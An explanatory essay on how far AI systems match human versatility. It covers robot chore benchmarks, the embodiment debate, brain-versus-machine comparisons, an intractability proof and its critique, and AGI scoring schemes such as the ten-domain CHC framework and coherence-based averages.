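Household chores test robots under less orderly conditions. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a “Humanoid Olympics” of 15 challenges, such as opening doors, using keys and washing a greasy pan. Under the rules in IEEE Spectrum, a robot had to work autonomously, be filmed in a single uncut video, and take no more than ten times as long as Holson did. He expected the challenges to take years to complete, but Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected* reports that Physical Intelligence's robot completed 11 of them within three months.

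In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explained that a person remotely guides the robot through the task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but the company used only cameras and more demonstrations. The result is good evidence that machines have the dexterity for such chores, although one uncut video shows only that a robot can do a chore once. It is weaker evidence of versatility, because the developers knew the tasks in advance and used demonstrations to train each skill, in the way Chollet warned about.

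In September 2026, Figure, a Californian robot maker, published a more relevant test. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. They finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. The same system, otherwise trained the same way but without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, managed 9 per cent. So learning from human behaviour helped the robots a good deal in new surroundings. But they had already trained on these chores elsewhere. Most adults could make a bed in an unfamiliar home nearly every time, and could also unblock the sink if someone explained how.

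Figures for an earlier DeepMind model help to separate these kinds of novelty. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives its average progress on tasks under familiar conditions as 0.83. The score was 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions and 0.70 on new tasks, but only 0.54, about a third lower than under familiar conditions, when the robot had to change its movements. This fits the complaint of Zador and colleagues that robots fail when objects differ modestly from the training examples, but here most of the trouble came from movement and rather little from vision.

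Developers often deal with such surprises one at a time. In Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, an executive at Fauna Robotics recalls that the company's robot could walk on almost every surface until it met one very rough, high-friction carpet. The engineers then bought a lot of carpets, which presumably solved that particular problem.

### Lending a body to a language model

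DeepMind and Figure train their models on movement, but language models train mainly on other things, so testing them on a robot shows how far general knowledge carries over into physical action. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had nine of them control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task with different rooms, lighting and details. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, adds that the robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote code to direct it, while a separate controller kept it balanced.

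The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. With partial credit it averaged 71 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. Progress is fast, since GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, averaged 46.1.

The average combines high scores on some tasks with low scores on others. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in all ten attempts at each of three other tasks (playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor), but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the remaining six. No model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together racked five dishes. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate trial, seven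 of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile.

RoboDojo, an academic benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks, shows a similar pattern. Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score, ahead of models companies had built specifically for robots. It did very well at tasks that need some book learning, such as arranging numbered tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that need precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths. A few more precision tasks in the benchmark could have put another model first.

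GPT-6 Astra was also slow, and had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. The human reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns takes about 10 milliseconds. Zador and colleagues use this reflex to argue for layered control, in which fast, simple circuits handle stability and slower ones make plans. The simulated humanoid already had a crude form of layered control, since the language model didn't have to keep it upright.

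Some of the delay comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, in this case a robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median of 4 minutes. A model can therefore be more capable than a poor robot score indicates, although four minutes is still slow for this task.

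### What neuroscientists disagree about

The evidence so far shows that machines are behind in physical action. Some neuroscientists go further and claim that the lack of a body also limits how well AI thinks. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, asked former seminar speakers about this and published their answers as *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026). Some answers seem a few years older than the publication, since one speaker uses GPT-4 as the example of a large model and another calls a 2023 film new.

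Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University thinks AI mainly finds statistical regularities and may struggle to generalise without a body. He suggests that putting networks in robots would let them learn how sight and touch go together. Kishore Kuchibhotla of Johns Hopkins University says the tight link between the brain and movement is essential for understanding how people learn and adapt, and that AI researchers mostly aren't pursuing it.

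Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London partly believes that human-like general intelligence needs a physical body, but he also thinks a sufficiently realistic digital world might be enough, as long as the system has goals and something to interact with. Timothy Dunn of Duke University expects more general AI to come from large, unlabelled datasets of several kinds, such as pictures and sound, and doesn't mention needing a body. Jianhua Cang of the University of Virginia compares AI to an aeroplane, which doesn't fly as birds do but carries passengers between continents better than any bird could.

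Researchers could test the disagreement between Whiteway and Dunn by training one model on recordings of people's actions and an otherwise identical one on a robot's own attempts, then comparing how well they handle unfamiliar objects. Figure's result slightly favours Dunn, because recorded human behaviour raised success from 9 to 56 per cent. It doesn't settle the matter, since every version of the system also had training for the specific tasks.

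### Whether general intelligence requires a body

People with severe paralysis are a counterexample to the view that general intelligence requires the ability to act in the physical world. Stephen Hawking continued to do physics for decades while almost unable to move, and nobody thought he had lost his general intelligence. If we don't hold his inability to do physical tasks such as cooking against him, it seems unfair to hold the same inability against a language model.

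The standard reply is that Hawking could still see and hear, and had moved normally until early adulthood. On this view, someone paralysed as an adult keeps what they learned from physical experience. Zador and colleagues give the example of the word “heavy”, which a child learns after months of picking things up, whereas a language model learns it from the words that tend to appear nearby.

The part of the reply about history proves less than it seems. Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, never crawl or walk, yet they generally learn to speak and reason, so a childhood of running and climbing is evidently not essential. But these children have their senses, and from birth they can affect the people around them, if only by crying to be fed. No human case shows what a mind would be like with no senses and no interaction. Current models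 aren't quite in that position either, since many take in pictures and can act on a computer and observe the result.

The comparison with paralysis also works only if the models lack nothing but a body. Someone who has lost the use of their hands could still talk a helper through loading a washing machine, and a language model probably could too. But when Artificial Analysis gave the models a simulated body to control, they couldn't load the machine themselves. The clumsy simulated hands may partly explain this, but Tesla's human operators did useful work through an awkward robot body, so the failure seems to reflect a real gap in the models' ability.

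Whether that gap rules out general intelligence depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues' grid covers only non-physical tasks, so a system without a body could reach its highest level. People who say that AGI has already arrived usually mean something similar. Gubrud's original definition is more demanding because it included running a mine and flying an aeroplane, though software connected to the right equipment might meet some of it without arms or legs. Versatility in the ordinary sense also includes cooking, nursing and plumbing, which require a body and the skill to use it in unfamiliar places.

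## Must a machine work like a brain to match human versatility?

Brains replay the day's events during sleep, regulate their own learning with dopamine, and develop inside bodies that they control. Neuroscientists often cite features like these to explain why people are versatile, and some conclude that machines without them must still be far behind. If F stands for any such feature, the argument is:

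- Brains have F.
- F helps to make people versatile.
- Machines lack F.
- So machines are far from versatile.

The argument works only if nothing else could do what F does, so all three premises can be true and the conclusion false. Gills help a fish stay under water, for example, but a submarine does so without them. Even among animals, neuroscientists can't assume that nothing else could do the job, since Zheng and colleagues' mice learned a maze without a neocortex or a hippocampus.

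A machine that works quite differently from a brain arguably has no track record of versatility, because brains are the only things everyone agrees are versatile. That is a good reason to expect less of the machine before anyone has tested it, but test results should replace that expectation once they exist.

### The brain features that machines lack

In *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, Richard Granger compares artificial networks with brain circuits and finds little in common. Both consist of simple units that work in parallel and learn from data. But engineers have copied few of the brain's other features, such as the differences in position and timing between cells that excite their neighbours and cells that inhibit them. The usual training method also needs an error signal that specifies how the connections should change, and Granger says the brain's wiring carries no such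 signal.

Granger admits that nobody yet knows which features of the brain produce which abilities. This is a serious gap in the argument, because a feature that machines lack could be essential or incidental. His examples date from about 2020, and he listed reasoning among the abilities in which machines were markedly inferior. By 2026 language models had proved new theorems, and developers still trained them with error signals.

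He has a better argument about mistakes, similar to the one about DALL-E 2's miscounted fingers. Employers don't test whether a job applicant would put a phone in the coffee maker, so they could easily miss a machine that would. In the 1990s researchers thought they were succeeding at handwriting recognition, and reported scores such as 91.4 per cent. Then websites began asking visitors to read CAPTCHAs, distorted letters that people found easy, and the programs did abysmally. According to Granger, 14 years passed before anyone published a method that reliably handled many of the popular versions. So a good score from an unfamiliar mechanism deserves some suspicion. But engineers closed the gap without first finding out how the brain reads.

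### What a system does and how it does it

The vision scientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with sorting.

| Marr's level | Question | Sorting a hand of cards |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Put the cards in order |
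| Algorithmic | What steps does it take? | Keep swapping neighbours that are out of order, or pick up one card at a time and slot it into place |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | A brain, a computer, or a row of people each holding a card |

Given the cards 7, 3 and 5, the swapping method produces 3, 7, 5 and then 3, 5, 7. The slotting method starts with 7, then produces 3, 7 and finally 3, 5, 7. Someone who sees only the finished hand can't tell which method the player used. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone can't reveal the algorithm behind it. It also follows that systems with different algorithms can have the same ability, which is why Google DeepMind's AGI framework measures only what a system achieves.

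How a machine works still matters for cases that nobody has tested. A table listing all 135,304 ways to hold one, two or three cards from a standard pack, each with the correct order, would sort those hands perfectly but could not sort a hand of four. A tester who never dealt more than three cards would not discover this, but someone who knew the system was a table would predict it. So a framework based only on results needs a wide range of tests, including some that the framework's designers choose based on how they suspect the machine works.

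It is hard to prove that any feature of the brain, such as the loops in its wiring, is indispensable. Signals in the brain travel both forward and back, while in standard vision networks they travel only forward. Some researchers have argued that certain visual tasks require such loops, or recurrence. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, reply that engineers can unroll any loop that runs for a finite time into a longer one-way network.

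Suppose a unit adds half of its previous output to each new input. With inputs of 4, 2 and 1, its outputs are 4, then 2 + 2 = 4, then 1 + 2 = 3. A one-way network can get the same final answer by calculating ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 + 1 = 3. The loop saves memory, cells and energy, but it doesn't make any new answer possible.

Wichmann and Geirhos add that deep networks as a class can represent any mapping from inputs to outputs, so one network's failure doesn't show that no network could succeed. However, a network that could represent a skill may never learn it from a realistic amount of data. Brain features such as replay are therefore more likely to affect how much data a machine needs to learn than what it could eventually do.

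### How alike networks and people are

Wichmann and Geirhos judged vision networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise everyday objects at a glance. The networks predicted human recognition better than any earlier models, but they seemed to reach their answers differently from people. BagNet, a network that processes only small patches of a picture, cannot register an object's overall shape, yet several standard networks resembled it in their errors and in the features they were sensitive to.

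Networks have much more trouble than people do in recognising objects from unusual viewpoints. In one experiment, networks that typically got 70 to 80 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures right fell below 20 per cent on objects seen from awkward angles, and the best stayed below 50 per cent. People recognised the published examples easily. The researchers had searched for the worst angles, so these figures exaggerate how often a network would fail in normal use, but they do show a gap in ability.

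Adversarial images are pictures altered slightly to fool a network. Wichmann and Geirhos changed each pixel of a photograph of bananas by at most 1 per cent, and a standard network then classified it as a crocodile. They conjecture that no change that small could make a person misidentify a picture in this way. They also suggest that one could assemble a set of pictures that people name easily and networks always get wrong, and a set of distorted pictures with nearly the opposite result.

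Whether networks become more brain-like as they improve depends on what researchers compare. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the firing of neurons in a visual area of monkeys' brains. Networks newer than AlexNet also tend to make more human-like errors and to use shape more as people do. But in Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 experiments, some networks matched human accuracy on distorted pictures, though their errors agreed with people's only about half as well as people's errors agreed with one another's. Xu and colleagues later found more human-like errors in models that learn from both pictures and words.

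Networks' accuracy and their similarity to the brain have therefore often risen together, but a network can become much more accurate without a comparable gain in similarity. This is evidence against the idea that machines must see as we do to see well. Failures with unusual viewpoints count against a machine's versatility whether or not a more brain-like design would fix them.

### When an unfair test creates a difference

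Some apparent differences between humans and machines come from how they are tested. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists put on a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They evidently expect things to fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge when they handle toys.

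Fairer tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might have failed to speak only because their throats are the wrong shape, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

Firestone applies the same reasoning to machine vision.

| Apparent difference | Fairer test | Result |
|---|---|---|
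| Networks label a meaningless pattern “crossword puzzle”, and people don't | People also had to choose from the network's labels | People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict |
| As a picture shrinks to a small patch, people suddenly stop recognising it, while networks get worse gradually | Researchers used patches selected for the networks instead of for people | The networks' accuracy also dropped suddenly |
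| Networks call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant | Researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture was no guide | The networks called it a cat |

Firestone also cites Elsayed and colleagues, who put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and altered a picture of a cat until the networks called it a dog. People who saw it briefly tended to call it a dog too. Wichmann and Geirhos think readers often overinterpret this experiment. The pictures appeared for only about 70 milliseconds, so people choosing between two labels were right just 75 per cent of the time even when the pictures were unaltered. The alterations were larger than the ones that usually fool networks, and the two labels were for similar things, such as cat and dog. The limits of the eye may explain some of the difference between people and machines, but this experiment doesn't show that people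 are as easy to fool as networks.

Unequal conditions can also make machines seem more capable than they are. Firestone notes that programs playing video games have often been able to see the whole map and react faster than any person could, so a win doesn't necessarily show better strategy. Poor controls can instead limit a machine's performance, as they did with Astra's robot arms.

Firestone proposes changing the test to see whether a failure persists, which keeps defenders of AI from excusing every failure. He describes one that did persist. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge simple drawings. The networks could learn whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance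 after a million. Firestone considers this a real difference because people and networks chose between the same two answers, and ducklings and insects can manage similar tasks. He notes that another team did find a network that could solve such problems, though by inefficient brute force, so the missing ingredient made learning far harder but not impossible.

### A proof that learning from human data is hopeless

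Van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved mathematically that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning it is possible in principle but would take an astronomical amount of time. This is a much stronger claim than any of these experiments could support.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with every advantage. The engineer can collect as many examples as desired of situations and what people do in them, free of errors, and can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. A suitable program certainly exists, and it fits in the available memory. The engineer only has to find a program A that satisfies

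probability that A(s) is in B(s) ≥ |B(s)| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B(s) is the set of things people might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The bars mean the number of items in a set, so |B(s)| ÷ |B| is the score from guessing at random. The length of a situation's description is n, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

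This is a very low bar. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n at 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program would need to succeed 1.01 per cent of the time. The learning method can even fail on most runs, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

A method counts as tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer running at a billion steps a second 40 trillion years.

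The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets sample inputs with yes-or-no answers, and is promised that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must work out which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, meaning an efficient method for it would also solve a huge family of problems that most computer scientists think have no efficient solution.

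Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone could feed it the puzzle's samples and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, the answer would be "perfect". If the method kept failing over many runs, the answer would almost certainly be "chance". The method would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently, so if the puzzle has no efficient solution, no such method exists.

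NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out a method that is efficient on every possible input, but not one that is efficient on most inputs or on all the inputs that come up in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues think the worst case matters here because they are disputing the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that no one can say a search is bound to succeed without a method that is guaranteed to work. They also argue that human thought can deal with an unlimited range of situations, so engineers can't restrict themselves to easy ones. In their view, engineers couldn't build the abilities one by one either, because efficiently combining them would contradict the theorem. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a “decoy”, wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it seems.

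### The structure that the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof does not match the claim, which is about learning from human behaviour. The proof uses samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns nobody could learn, such as the output of a code designed to look random. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those samples. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

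Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to contain objects with parts. A learning method can exploit this structure through its inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to try some patterns before others. Networks designed for pictures learned ImageNet partly because their wiring suits the structure of natural images.

Guerzhoy also uses ImageNet to test the proof, replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs". Every step of the mathematics stays the same, and the conclusion is that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs. Machines have learned to do so, so something in the proof must be wrong. By the same argument, it would be intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is a trivial task.

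Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised engineer has an easier job than real engineers, so the real job must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy accepts that perfect data make the job easier, but argues that allowing arbitrary patterns in place of human ones may make it much harder. The result therefore doesn't set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people with pen and paper can carry out very complicated procedures, including encryption. No machine could learn to predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, but neither could another person, so the failure wouldn't make the machine less human-like. Guerzhoy adds that learning might become easier if the data included people's working as well as their final answers. He thinks a valid proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that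 the hard cases matter.

Worst-case results have been poor guides to what engineers can do. Van Rooij's (2018) table of supposedly intractable theories includes Judd's 1990 result on setting the weights of a neural network, yet developers now routinely set billions of weights. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, goes further and says that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits that efficient solutions to NP-hard problems would bring.

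The table also lists theories of planning, vision and belief, all things people do every day. When a theory of a human ability is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues recommend looking for a small revision that makes it tractable and keeps its main idea. This advice seems to apply to their own account of learning, where the obvious revision is to limit the data to patterns that people actually produce.

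Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, which suggests that much of it is learnable. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how the required resources grow as situations become more complex, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour as a whole is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. But even a repaired theorem would be about imitating people, and a machine could be versatile without doing that. For example, when a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, it isn't reproducing anything a person did.

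## How evenly are machine abilities spread across the range of human abilities?

A machine that works quite differently from a brain may have a quite different mix of abilities. In one 2025 assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for remembering something from the day before. Researchers use the term "jagged profile" for very high ability in some areas combined with weak ability in others that people find easy. How far a jagged machine falls short of human versatility depends on which abilities count and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

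### All the tasks a computer could pose

The Legg-Hutter score avoids choosing a list of abilities by covering every task that a computer could in principle pose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as

Υ(π) = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the system under test, and μ is an environment, meaning anything the system can act in and get rewards from, such as a maze or a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the list itself.

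Each extra bit needed to specify an environment halves its weight, so a 20-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. This weighting favours systems that try simple explanations first.

As with Chollet's formula, nobody can compute the score, because it depends on finding the shortest program for a job. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem. To know that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which Legg co-wrote, treats the definition as only theoretical and proposes an approximation for testing real systems.

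The weights are also poorly suited to measuring human versatility. They favour environments that a short program can describe, such as noughts and crosses, over more complex ones, such as a working kitchen. A system could therefore fail at nearly everything people do and lose very little of its score. To compare machines with people, it makes more sense to start from a list of human abilities.

### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

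*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of mental abilities from psychology. It defines AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory the paper uses.

That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. For more than a century, researchers have given people many tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. The model arranges the results in three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. These cluster into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and the top layer is a single general factor, known as g. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the model.

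*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes one version with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities because they want to assess a mind, not its sensors or limbs. They group the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
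|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hear two short tunes and say whether they were the same | 2 | 4 |
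| Long-term memory storage | Give the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which shape is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of a picture as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
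| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points come from specified tasks, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes the method hard to train for, but it also means two careful graders could reach different totals.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Most of the gain came in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and none came in long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval or speed. It scored zero for storage because its weights stayed fixed after training, and it lost points for retrieval because it often made up facts. In reasoning, it failed a card-sorting test in which the examiner never states the rule and only says "right" or "wrong" after each attempt.

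No domain can score more than 10, so the total measures only where a machine falls short of people. GPT-5 reads and writes much faster than anyone, but it scored 3 for speed because it was slow at the other seven speed tasks or could not do them. It had full marks for mathematics, so the new theorems that models proved in 2026 would not raise its score.

A score of 57 also doesn't mean 57 per cent of an ordinary graduate's ability. The sample questions cover topics such as the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a degree requires. They report no total score for any actual person.

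### What has changed since GPT-5

Nobody seems to have published a ten-domain score for any 2026 model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still takes its scores from the original paper.

Other measures show that models have improved since then, but not how evenly they have improved across different abilities. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability index, on which GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) 155 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162. The scores are not percentages of human ability, and a seven-point rise could come from coding alone.

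Individual tests show the gaps more clearly. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reviews the domains where GPT-5 lost points. Adam Khoja also worked on the definition. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8, against a human average of 88.9. On a test of keeping track of one's position in a scene, the same two models scored 38.8 and 59.7 per cent, still below the average person. But when models had to judge whether events in videos were physically possible, the best did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of these gaps, and think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough.

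By November 2026 the gaps had become harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he writes that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts. He judged work on a computer, which leaves out much of what people do, and his evidence is a series of trials, not a score. If he is right, a new assessment would probably give such a model more than GPT-5's 4 points for retrieval.

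### How the choice of weights changes the total

Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain the same weight to reward breadth, and say that other weightings could be reasonable. The choice makes a large difference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also builds a generality score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but gives half the weight to sensing and moving:

generality = 0.5 × average score for cognitive domains + 0.5 × score for sensing and moving.

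A machine that was perfect at every mental task but had no body would score 100 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and 50 per cent on this one. If all 16 broad abilities, five of which are physical, had equal weight, the machine would score 11 ÷ 16, or 69 per cent. The LAPITHS score also leaves out memory and speed, which its framework assesses separately, so GPT-5's worst domain would not lower its score.

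No experiment can show which of these weightings is correct, because they reflect different views of what generality should include. AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general" (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*).

### When an average hides a gap

Even with agreed weights, an average can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero for long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia that the total would conceal. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise propose profiles across ten faculties.

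Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but changes how it combines the domains. In an ordinary average, 40 points above the mean in one domain exactly cancel 40 points below it in another. Fourati uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable setting, p:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p),

where s stands for each domain's score in turn. When p is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula as written would divide by zero, so the geometric mean takes its place: multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score.

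Suppose one machine scores 50 per cent in all ten domains, and another scores 90 per cent in five and 10 per cent in the other five.

| | Ten domains at 50% | Five at 90%, five at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| p = 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 50 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 50 | 10 |
| Fourati's measure | 50 | 31.5 |

The second machine has as many scores of 90 as of 10, so its geometric mean is the square root of 90 × 10, which is 30. Fourati's measure, in the last row, is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27 per cent to 7 per cent, and GPT-5 drops from 58 per cent (one point above the published total) to 24 per cent.

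GPT-5's low score depends heavily on its zero in long-term memory storage. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny floor, in effect a millionth of full marks, and gets a geometric mean of 16. With a floor of 1 per cent, the geometric mean would be 39 and the overall measure about 36 instead of 24. Nobody can test memory finely enough to say which floor is right. Fourati also imagines a successor that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30 per cent in long-term memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, but its score on Fourati's measure would more than double, to about 55.

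The heavy penalty for that zero is justified if every domain is essential to general intelligence, as Fourati assumes. But someone born deaf would score zero for auditory processing. Even with full marks in the other nine domains, their geometric mean under the same rule would be 25, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Nearly every long job needs memory, so an ordinary average penalizes its absence too lightly. But Fourati's measure penalizes people too heavily for lacking abilities they can do without. His formula treats every domain the same, so someone has to decide which abilities are essential before using it.

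Fourati also applied the measure to 17 published benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 per cent. That looks far more balanced than GPT-5's 24 per cent, but none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything from one session to the next. Fourati acknowledges that such a score can only reveal gaps in abilities that the benchmarks cover.

The same results show that a weakness can be specific to one model rather than common to machines in general. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2 per cent on a test of repairing software, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 76.3 per cent. On a test of finding items on a computer screen, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7 per cent and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 per cent.

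### Whether abilities rise together

People's abilities are uneven too, but they are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a general factor, g, explains this. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity, such as the brain's efficiency, or just a summary of many overlapping skills. Either way, a person's score on one test helps predict their scores on others.

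The strength of such a factor depends on how closely the scores correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such link. If k tests all correlate with one another by the same amount r, the factor accounts for

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

of the variation. With four tests and a correlation of 0.3, that is 47.5 per cent, which is typical for people. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 92.5 per cent, close to the 92 per cent that Krakauer found on four benchmarks among language models from 2023 and early 2024.

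Krakauer's data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, although 58 per cent of the scores are missing. Wherever there were enough scores to compare two benchmarks, models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation in their scores.

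Part of this only reflects newer models being better at everything, so Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time. One factor still explained 77 per cent of the remaining variation, so even among models released at about the same time, those that do well on some of these tests tend to do well on the others.

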